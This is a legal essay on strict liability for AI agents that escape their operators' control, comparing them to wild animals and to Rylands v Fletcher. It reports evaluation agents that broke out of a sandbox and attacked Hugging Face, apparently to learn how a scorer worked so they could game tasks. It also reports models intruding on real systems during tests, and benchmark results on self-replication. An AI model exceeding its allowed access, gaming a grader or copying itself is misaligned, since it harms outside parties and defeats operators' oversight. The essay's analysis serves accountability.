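# Strict liability for AI agents that escape control

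## What an AI escape is, and who pays for harm by default

Strict liability makes people or companies pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Most other accidents fall under negligence, where the injured person gets compensation only by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers disagree about which rule should govern AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a goal by taking actions on computers with little or no step-by-step human instruction. The hard case is an escape, in which an agent acts outside the computers, accounts or limits its operator meant to keep it within.

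When an escaped agent harms a stranger, negligence law leaves the loss with the stranger unless they can prove carelessness. The parties who might pay instead are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which sets an agent running for its own purposes. One company can be both, as OpenAI was in the best-documented escape so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a standard set of tasks that measures how well an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says it ran such tests in a sandbox, an environment that should have kept the agents away from the internet and the company's internal systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could really do. The agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a research model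 that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working in groups.

The relevant runs began on July 8 with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a software service inside the test environment, which gave them a path to the public internet. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment from the company.

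Hugging Face's engineers thought the agents attacked to steal the test solutions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and within hours the group had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer. The agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of those active on the board during its main phase joined in without any human telling them to.

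Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 workers of Hugging Face's live dataset service, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories, by OpenAI's count. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security. OpenAI confirmed that its models had also entered four accounts on four outside services (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

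The clean-up was probably the larger burden. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face revoked credentials, rebuilt compromised machines and worked with outside forensic specialists, although it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The rebuild eventually covered around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Staff struggled to tell malicious code from the harmless test code the agents had left behind, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

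Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, and told the public on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a Hugging Face customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert inside OpenAI on July 19 led its staff to the connection on July 20, and the company disclosed it on July 21. By then about a week had passed since the breach, a delay that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treated as one of the main findings. (How investigators tied the attack to OpenAI, and how far anyone can rely on the agents' own records, belongs with the tracing of harms, further on.)

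OpenAI had warnings before the escape. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service through which other agents later escaped. They took the compromised installation offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cyber testing on July 7, a day before the escape began. OpenAI concedes that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

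The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading developer, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems ran a malicious software package that Claude had published. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

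Those models did not have to break through any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the machines with live internet access. Claude's instructions said they had none, so it mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while the newest model stopped. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported a similar disclosure by Meta in August, again after a configuration error by Irregular. The radio reporter Huo (2026) stressed that Meta's model had not hacked its way out.

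An agent that gets out by using access the operator left open has still escaped under the definition above, because the operator meant to confine it and it acted outside the limits. In a negligence case, though, leaving that access open is much easier to call careless than failing to know about a flaw that nobody had found.

### Three things called escape

The word covers at least three different events, and they leave the operator with very different amounts of control.

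In July 2026 the agents sent commands to outside systems and read the replies, while the models kept running on OpenAI's own machines. Some of the agents' scripts ran on other people's computers, and the agents used a stranger's cloud application as a base. The operator can end this kind of escape by switching off the model, which is still on its own machines. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20 and all use of the research model by July 25. The Anthropic and Meta cases seem to be of the same kind, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents.

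The loss of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a different event. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. A spy, a disgruntled employee or an agent with access to the right files could take them. The copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and that person then becomes its deployer. But the original operator can't shut the copy down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, so nobody needs to steal them, and the developer never had the ability to shut down other people's copies.

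The third event is self-propagation, which is what people who worry about loss of control usually have in mind. An agent copies itself to other machines and keeps running there without its operator. No single party can shut down all the copies, and by the time one of them does harm, there may be no one who can usefully be called its deployer. A model cannot normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent with access to the file system where they are stored could copy the file and start a new instance of itself.

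A claimant harmed in the July 2026 incident can easily identify a defendant, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents, owned the machines and kept the logs. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief is the natural defendant but may be impossible to find. If an agent is self-propagating, the developer may be the only party left to sue. The legal argument therefore depends partly on how likely self-propagation is.

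### Whether models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting model weights out of a secured system, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. Models attempt short tasks for each ability. In one early round, five leading models could rent cloud machines and get weights past simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that providers run on new customers.

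RepliBench runs its tests in a sandbox and, where possible, simulates services such as payment processors and cloud providers. According to UK AISI, a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

The reassuring result is going away. Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. At that point, AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. In discussing its results for the third quarter of 2025, AISI cautions that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

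Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then tested the whole chain at once. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), it ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent had to break into a test machine, install a copy of a model there and get the copy to respond. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. It went ahead in the other 47, and 9 of those ended with a working copy (19% of the 47, or 7% of all 124). In the runs without a refusal, the agent took full control of the target 64% of the time, but the helper agent it then started found the model files only 26% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy.

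*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports higher success rates for other models, with 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only a single high-end chip, 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 81% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A successful copy could then attack a new target and make more copies.

In the tests behind the 81%, Palisade had Opus and GPT install Qwen's weights because both run on their makers' servers and can't access their own, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it could spread another developer's model. The agents were also following instructions to replicate, in an isolated environment, so the scores measure their ability to replicate, not their inclination to. In Palisade's public simulator, Opus generates 13,000 copies within twelve hours, but the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of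 targets and should carry little weight as a forecast.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a real, defended company without instructions to do so, but they did not copy themselves. Palisade's agents copied models on request, onto machines prepared for the test. No public evidence yet shows one agent doing both, but that gap is narrower than it looks. In the near term, the agent most likely to do both is probably an open-weight model run by a reckless or malicious deployer, because its weights are already available and the smaller versions run on modest hardware. A large commercial model would have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems and find enough chips to run them. Newer models have come out since both sets of tests, so the scores more likely understate current ability than overstate it.

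### What a claimant must prove

Someone who suffers a loss from any of these escapes starts with tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, which requires no special AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that US tort law already applies to AI developers by default, and much of its analysis carries over to other common-law countries such as the UK and Canada. The legal experts consulted for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* thought negligence was the most likely claim after the summer's incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue (the lawsuit over the incident is discussed below under vicarious and product liability). A company in Hugging Face's position that did sue for negligence would have to prove that duty, breach, causation and compensable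 harm were each more likely than not.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. This is rarely disputed in cases of injury or property damage, because everyone owes a general duty of care to people whose bodies or belongings their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Each incident makes it harder for an AI company to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical escape from a test environment, involving a computer worm that a model writes during an evaluation, two years before a real escape happened. After the summer of 2026, a developer running similar tests would have trouble calling the risk unforeseeable.

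Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts consider industry practice, safety standards, expert opinion and any statute the defendant broke. In the July incident, a claimant would point first to the June 27 alert and the decision to let the run continue, and then to the July 7 restart. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then used one nobody knew about. A jury could reasonably side with either party.

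To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognise. A flaw in another company's software, login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems all contributed to the July incident. OpenAI could blame each of these, but probably not the agents themselves, because a new Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. According to Independent Tribune, a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility.

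Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach of duty, but must still identify the defendant, prove causation and show a kind of harm that the rule covers.

A hypothetical escape shows how much that changes. A developer tests a new agent in a sealed environment built to the best current standard. Outside experts have tried to break out of it and failed, and staff watch the agent round the clock. The agent finds an unknown flaw, gets onto the internet and tampers with the control system of a refrigerated warehouse. Staff see the alarm and switch the agent off within ten minutes. But the cooling stays off overnight, and $2 million worth of vaccines spoil.

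Under negligence, the warehouse owner has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not. Suppose the owner's expert suggests a second, physically separate network, which would have cost $500,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of an escape from 2% to 1%. A common test, which the American judge Learned Hand put as a formula in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If an escape does $20 million of damage on average, the extra network prevents 1% of that, or $200,000 a year. This is less than the network costs, so leaving it out was reasonable, and the owner loses the case and bears the $2 million. Under strict liability, the owner doesn't have to name a missed precaution, and the developer pays.

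If the developer had left the agent unwatched over a weekend to save on wages, it would be liable under strict liability, and also under negligence if the owner could prove the staffing gap from the developer's records. The choice of rule therefore decides who pays when reasonable care would not have prevented the escape, or when the developer was careless but the claimant cannot get the proof. The second kind of case may well be more common, because AI companies hold so much of the evidence.

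### Losses that may not count

Spoiled vaccines are an easy case of harm because they are physical goods. Suppose instead that the agent copies the warehouse's customer list and locks its booking system for two days. Nothing spoils, but the owner loses $300,000 of business and pays a security firm $200,000 to check and rebuild the computers. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. In many courts the owner would recover little or none of it, even if the defendant was careless.

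In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1973, contractors negligently cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory the value of the metal ruined in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal. It refused the profit on four further batches that the factory could have processed while the power was off, because that loss did not follow from damage to the factory's property.

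US law draws a similar line with more exceptions, and for strict liability it tends to draw it firmly. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm, meaning bodily injury or damage to land and tangible goods. (An abnormally dangerous activity is one that stays highly risky despite care and is not in common use.)

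Part of the reason is that these rules developed around straying animals, floods and explosions, which mostly damage property and injure people. A more principled reason is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. An explosion damages the buildings within its range, whereas an outage at one hosting company can cost all its customers money, and their customers too, with no natural limit. van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. Negligence law restricts claims to those against careless defendants. Strict liability doesn't, so it relies more on limiting the kinds of harm it covers. Economists add that some financial loss is only a transfer. If the warehouse's customers book with a rival for two days, the rival gains much of what the warehouse loses. That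 argument applies to lost bookings but not to clean-up costs, because the escape created work that somebody had to do.

Most of the harm an escaped agent is likely to cause is unprotected because it isn't physical. When an agent copies data, the owner still has the data. Downtime means lost income, but the machines are intact, and a clean-up bill covers the work of making sure that working machines are safe to use. Hugging Face's known losses in July 2026 are nearly all of these types. A strict liability rule limited to physical harm might have given it almost nothing, however clear OpenAI's responsibility for the agents was.

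A claimant can respond that a computer that no longer does its job is damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers that lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage, because physical damage includes loss of use and function. Three years later, in *America Online v St. Paul Mercury*, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting the wording of a policy, so neither decision settles how a court would rule in tort. The argument looks strongest for a company whose servers an agent has wiped. Hugging Face rebuilt machines because its staff could not be sure they were clean. The argument looks weaker for those machines, because some of them may have had nothing wrong with them.

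Legislatures can move the line, and the US Congress has done so for hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, lets some victims sue and counts the reasonable cost of investigating a breach and restoring the system as a loss. Hugging Face's costs fit that description fairly well. But the Act requires intent, and law firms quoted by Independent Tribune warned their clients that no court has yet worked out how to find intent when an AI program made the intrusion and no human meant it to. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes Schneier on Security, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. Its author, Robert Morris, was convicted, and the appeals court held that prosecutors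 had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. However, Morris released the worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI's staff were trying to contain their agents.

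## The escaped wild animal rule applied to AI agents

If a tiger escapes and mauls a passer-by, its keeper is liable even if the cage was a good one. Some scholars think whoever runs a dangerous AI agent should be liable in the same way. The existing rules cover only animals, so a court would have to extend them by analogy, or a legislature would have to write a counterpart for software. The rules are still worth studying because judges have spent nearly two centuries deciding who is liable for harm caused by something that acts by itself, escapes and breeds.

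### How keepers became liable without fault

The leading early case, *May v Burdett* (1846), concerned a pet monkey that bit someone. The defence objected that the claimant had not alleged carelessness. Lord Denman replied that the claimant did not have to, because the wrong lay in keeping the animal after learning that it attacked people. A Massachusetts court quoted his reply a few years later in *Popplewell v. Pierce*.

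*Filburn v People's Palace* (1890) removed the need to prove that the keeper knew an animal was dangerous when its whole class is dangerous. An elephant on show injured the claimant, and the exhibitors had to pay even though they had not known it was dangerous. Lord Justice Bowen wrote, "People must not be wiser than the experience of mankind", in a judgment that the Court of Appeal quoted in *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940). If experience shows that a class of animal is dangerous, anyone who keeps one does so at their own risk, however tame it seems. If the class is harmless, the keeper is strictly liable only if they knew that this animal was likely to do harm.

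Liability can depend on whether the law classes a kind of animal as wild or domestic. In *McQuaker*, a zoo camel seriously injured a visitor's hand. The visitor lost because the evidence was that camels no longer lived wild anywhere, so the court classed them with horses and dogs, and nobody could show that the zoo's owner knew this camel was vicious. Training an individual animal does not change its class. Casebriefs summarises an English case in which a circus was strictly liable after its tame elephant chased a barking dog and hurt a bystander.

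Under the American version of the rule, section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the section, which defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury. Under section 23, the owner or possessor of an animal such as a vicious dog is strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm comes from those tendencies.

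An owner can be strictly liable for a wild animal that hasn't escaped. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* includes a 1962 Colorado case in which a coyote on a 15-foot chain bit a four-year-old. Its owners were liable without proof of carelessness, but their landlord was not liable. The same collection has an Iowa case about a caged tiger that savaged a man's hand after the mayor and various children had petted it safely. The Iowa court relied on the previous edition of the *Restatement*, under which an owner who reasonably believes a wild animal is tame still takes the risk that it will revert. The owner also stays liable if an unforeseeable force of nature, or someone else's innocent or negligent act, contributed to the harm.

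American courts do not impose strict liability for every physical harm an escaped wild animal causes. In *Byram v. Main*, a Maine court repeated the *Restatement*'s example of a tame bear that escapes, falls asleep on a road at night and is hit by a careful driver. The bear's keeper is not strictly liable, because lying in the road is not what makes bears dangerous. English law is stricter. According to an Oxford University Press textbook chapter on animals, the keeper of an elephant would be liable even if it merely stumbled and broke something.

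### The case for treating agents like tigers

The best argument for the comparison is that strict liability covers the decision to keep something dangerous at all, which negligence courts don't normally examine. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, points out that a negligence court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not normally whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Someone could keep a tiger with every reasonable precaution and still expose the neighbours to a risk that isn't worth taking. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for the resulting harm despite those precautions. Weil thinks the same reasoning covers frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe and a developer can follow best practice while still creating a serious danger.

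The July 2026 incident fits this argument well. OpenAI chose what to train, which safeguards to switch off and how many agents to run, and Hugging Face had no say in these choices. The agents got out through an unknown flaw, which resembles a storm that knocks down an animal's fence. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the flaw, but it mattered only because of the agents OpenAI was containing.

The keeper is also easy to identify, because OpenAI possessed the models throughout, much as the Colorado couple still possessed a coyote that bit from the end of its chain. It is harder to show that agents should count as wild animals under the rule, and to decide what happens when a copy actually leaves the company's possession.

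### Whether agents form a dangerous species

England replaced its common-law rules on dangerous animals with the *Animals Act 1971*. Section 2(1) makes any keeper of an animal from a dangerous species liable for the damage it causes, with a few exceptions, such as damage that is wholly the victim's own fault. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands and its fully grown animals are normally either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or likely to make any damage they do cause severe. (Because the test is now a local one, a camel's tameness abroad no longer helps its keeper.)

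The English definition suits agents better than the American one in section 22. An agent that rarely escapes but does enormous damage when it does could meet the English test. Under section 22, a claimant would have to show that agents as a category are likely to cause personal injury. Agents that break into computers mostly harm data and businesses, so I expect that claim to fail, at least until agents routinely control machinery.

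The classification also depends on how broad the category is. If it includes every AI agent, a court would probably class them with camels, since most book travel and write code. Common use influenced a court in colonial Burma, where people used elephants for ordinary work. It thought it would be plainly unjust to make owners pay without proof of negligence or of a known vice. Agents in a narrower category, such as those that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, look much more like tigers. The *Animals Act 1971* would allow that kind of narrowing for animals, since its definition of "species" includes sub-species and varieties. But AI agents differ from tigers in that the same model may sort email for one customer and attack servers for another, depending on its instructions and safeguards. Bowen's test also relies on long experience, and people have had very little experience of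 capable agents.

The rule for dogs may be more promising. Under section 2(2), the keeper of an animal from an ordinary species is strictly liable if three conditions hold:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it happened.
- The danger came from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or that appear only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
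- The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew about those characteristics.

The second condition also covers behavior that is normal only in particular circumstances. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Strict liability for animal owners* describes a case in which frightened horses bolted onto a main road and hit a car. Horses don't usually bolt, but frightened horses normally do, and the House of Lords held the owners liable without negligence. An agent that breaks out of its test environment only when it has an impossible task and weakened safeguards would fit this pattern. If the dog rule applied to agents, OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew, given what its responders found on July 5.

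A dog's first bite is a warning about that dog, but copies of an AI model share the same weights, so one copy's misbehaviour is a warning about all of them. The warning is imperfect because behaviour also depends on the task and the surroundings, and most of the July agents never joined the attack. It therefore makes sense to judge a particular model in a particular set-up. This avoids declaring all agents wild, but it gives the developer of a new model something like a free first bite. The English wording requires actual knowledge, so it could even reward a developer for not testing. The American wording, "reason to know", is better on this point.

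### Losing the animal without losing the liability

Someone who catches a wild animal can lose ownership when it escapes. In *Conti v. ASPCA* (1974), the Civil Court of the City of New York described a sea lion that escaped and turned up in a fish pond off the New Jersey coast, and whose owner could not get it back from the finder. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Loss of ownership of wildlife* (2011), a captor keeps ownership only by taking immediate steps to recapture the animal. In *Kesler v. Jones*, an Idaho court similarly found that a fox called Eva still belonged to her owners because they were chasing her when she died.

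These cases decide who may keep the animal. Who pays for the damage is a separate question, because the former owner's loss of title doesn't compensate the people the animal hurts. Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau, in a commentary quoted by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024), write that a captor may lose ownership of an escaped animal, especially if it joins an existing wild population, but generally remains liable.

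In English law, section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971* defines an animal's keeper as anyone who owns or possesses it. If no one owns or possesses the animal any longer, its last keeper remains the keeper until another person becomes one. Under an equivalent rule, a developer could not avoid liability by announcing that it had lost control of its agent.

American law is less clear. Section 22 refers only to an "owner or possessor", so it is open to argument whether it covers someone who is no longer either. The older *Restatement* made an exception for native animals that escape and return to the wild. This makes sense for a deer, which adds little to the danger from deer already in the woods, but not for a tiger. For non-native animals, the English textbook writer Winfield thought liability should continue until someone else takes permanent control, though he knew of no English decision on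 the point.

A self-propagating agent would count as a non-native animal today, because there is no population of stray agents for it to join. That could change if people let enough open-weight agents loose. A developer could then argue that its escaped agent had joined the strays, and this argument would be strongest when strays were doing the most damage. A legislature that borrowed the animal rule should therefore leave out the exception for native animals.

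### A copy on a stranger's server

Suppose an agent copies its weights from its developer's system to a university's computers, and from there turns off the cooling in the vaccine warehouse from the earlier example. Assume that a court accepts the agent as dangerous, either by class or by known tendency. The spoiled vaccines are physical harm, and tampering with other people's systems is exactly what made the agent dangerous, so the loss counts even under the stricter American approach. Before the escape the developer was plainly the keeper. (If a separate deployer was running the agent, it might be a keeper too; how the two should share the bill is a question for later.)

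If the escaped agent is a copy, the developer still has the original, unlike a zoo that has lost a tiger. A court would have to decide whether the copy counts as the same agent. If it does, the developer remains its keeper under the English rule. If it is a new agent, the developer never possessed it, and the claimant has to argue that owning the model means owning every copy. I think treating the copy as the same agent is more natural, since it has the same weights and is continuing the same task.

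The university is like a landowner with someone else's animal in a field. While its staff don't know about the copy, the university resembles the Colorado landlord. If a technician then notices the copy and leaves it running, an English case that DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024) describes is relevant. A horse kicked its owner at the premises where she kept it, and she sued the people who ran the premises, who had sometimes brought the horse in for her in bad weather. She lost her strict liability claim because a keeper must have active control of the animal at the time of the accident, and having it on your land is not enough. DWF, whose lawyers acted for the defendants, expects the ruling to help others in their position.

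By that standard, merely leaving a copy alone would probably not make the university its keeper. The claimant could argue that it does, because a technician can stop a program with one command, which nobody can do to a horse. But if the developer is liable only as the last keeper, winning that argument would end the developer's liability and might leave the claimant with a poorer defendant. Either way, the claimant can sue the university for negligence. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Civil Liability for Animals* explains that the special animal rules apply in addition to the ordinary ones.

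But if a technician puts the copy to work for the university, the university should count as a keeper. Section 6(4) protects people who take an animal in to stop it doing damage or to return it. A counterpart for agents would protect a security firm that isolates a copy to study it. That seems right, because otherwise the firm's safest legal course would be to leave the copy alone.

### Copies of copies

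The closest precedent is about wild boar. In the late nineteenth century, Austin Corbin stocked a private hunting park in New Hampshire with boar from Europe. A hurricane flattened parts of the fence in 1938, and some of the boar escaped and started breeding (Valley News, 2025). Landowners whose fields they dug up sued the association that ran the park. In *King v. Blue Mountain Forest Association* (1956), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that it made no difference whether the boar that did the damage were the original escapees or their offspring born in the wild.

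The decision was too narrow to settle liability for copies of copies. An 1895 statute had made the park's animals the association's property, and the judges relied on it to conclude that the offspring were too. They let the claim go ahead under the old rule for straying livestock, which makes owners strictly liable for damage to other people's land. They refused to adopt general strict liability for wild animals, noting that some recent American cases required negligence and that many older cases could have had the same outcome under a negligence rule. A court that won't apply strict liability for wild animals to boar is unlikely to extend it to software.

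The legislature had already gone further in a 1949 statute, which is still printed in the New Hampshire General Court's *Running at Large*. It required anyone who owned wild boar or had introduced them to the state, and had let them escape, to capture or exterminate the escapees "and their progeny" by April 1950. After that date they had to pay for the damage done by any that were left. The judges in *King* upheld the statute. It would be easy to adapt to self-propagating agents, because whoever introduced the animals is liable even if nobody still owns or possesses their descendants.

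The duty did not get rid of the boar. More escaped when firefighters opened the fence in 1953, and some eventually reached Vermont. Valley News credits hunters and better fencing for the sharp decline in boar numbers over the past 20 years. An AI developer would find a similar duty harder to meet because copies of the agent would be on other people's computers, and breaking in to delete them could be illegal.

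### Where the comparison fails

The comparison predates current AI agents. Richard Kelley and colleagues compared robots to animals in 2010, and Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins compared self-driving cars to dogs in 2013. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reviews and rejects these proposals. She still wants strict liability, but would base it on vicarious liability, treating an AI system like an employee whose employer pays for the harm the employee causes.

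Lior objects that sorting AI into wild and domesticated is arbitrary, since people train every system for some task and nobody can fully explain how any of them reaches its decisions. She adds that the sorting hardly matters, because both categories lead to strict liability. I think she is right that the line is hard to draw but wrong that it hardly matters. The man whose hand the camel bit lost his case because the court classed camels as domestic. Her point about training is also weaker than it looks, because the law treats elephants as wild even when they are tame, and holds their owners strictly liable.

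Lior also objects that people create AI systems for human purposes, whereas animals have needs of their own. This difference gives developers little defense, because if someone is strictly liable for keeping a tiger they did not make, having designed it should hardly excuse them. But the animal rule applies only to keepers. A breeder who sells a tiger is no longer its keeper, and by the same logic the developer of an open-weight model would no longer be liable under this rule once someone else downloaded and ran it. Holding that developer liable would require a different rule.

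Escaped animals can multiply too, as the boar did, but the boar took decades to spread, and hunters could keep up with them. Software can copy itself far faster, so the owner of one escaped agent could face a larger bill than any tiger owner ever has. A bill that large is a reason to worry about whether the developer could pay, but it's a poor reason to leave the loss with strangers, who had even less control over the number of copies.

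I think the most serious objection to the comparison is that a developer has far more control over a model than a keeper has over a tiger. A keeper can't do much about a tiger's character and can only cage it well or not keep it, so it is reasonable to impose liability without asking whether the keeper was careful. A developer can retrain a model, test it, limit its access, monitor it and switch it off, so a court deciding negligence has far more to examine. None of these measures works on a copy running somewhere else, which is where the comparison with an escaped animal is strongest.

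Even then, the livestock rule that succeeded in *King* may fit agents better than the tiger rule. It applies to animals that nobody thinks are dangerous, so the court does not have to decide whether agents are wild. Section 4 of the *Animals Act 1971* also lets a landowner recover the reasonable cost of keeping a stray and finding out whose it is, and Hugging Face spent much of July doing something similar.

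## Rylands v Fletcher and the escape of dangerous things

English judges also developed a much wider rule from the law on straying livestock. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn compared a mill owner whose reservoir had flooded a mine with a farmer whose cattle get out and eat a neighbour's corn, and held that both must pay without proof of carelessness. Because his rule covers dangerous things in general, a claimant wouldn't have to show that an AI agent is more like a tiger than a camel. The original rule is a remarkably good fit for an agent that escapes from a test environment, but later judges have added so many conditions that a claim by Hugging Face would almost certainly fail in England.

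### The flooded mine

John Rylands owned a cotton mill in Lancashire and paid an engineer and a contractor to build it a reservoir. The builders found five old mineshafts filled with soil and rubbish. Nobody knew that disused tunnels connected the shafts to Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The mine flooded twice, in 1860 and 1861, before Fletcher closed it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which compares the case with the summer's AI escapes.

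The engineer and the contractor had not taken reasonable care over the shafts. In the House of Lords' 1868 judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cairns, recounted that Rylands had played no part in the works and knew of no weakness in them. Fletcher first sued for negligence and lost. On appeal he argued that Rylands was liable even without negligence, and the Court of Exchequer Chamber agreed.

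Blackburn, who gave that court's judgment, held that anyone who brings something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" onto their land for their own purposes, and keeps it there, must keep it in "at his peril". If it escapes, they are liable for all the damage that naturally follows, unless they have a recognised excuse.

Rylands appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and lost again. Lord Cranworth said that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but contrasted the ordinary enjoyment of land with a "non-natural use". If water had gathered naturally on Rylands's land and drained into the mine, Fletcher would have had to put up with it. Rylands was liable because he had brought in water that was not there before.

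When *Rylands v Fletcher* was decided, two English reservoirs had burst within living memory, and the second burst, near Sheffield in 1864, had killed about 240 people. Lord Hoffmann, in the House of Lords case *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), thought *Rylands* was a response to public anxiety about dams. In his view, the judges stated the rule more broadly only because the common law works through principles rather than one-off solutions. Lawyers have argued since *Rylands* about whether Blackburn laid down a general rule for dangerous enterprises or a narrow one for neighbouring landowners.

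### The conditions that later judges added

In *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* (1947), the House of Lords refused to read *Rylands* as making anyone who runs an unusually dangerous enterprise liable for its accidents. Mrs Read was inspecting a munitions factory for the government in 1942 when a shell exploded and injured her. She did not allege negligence. Viscount Simon defined an escape as movement from a place that the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside that occupation or control. The shell exploded inside the factory, so nothing had escaped, though a neighbour whose windows were blown in would have had a much better claim.

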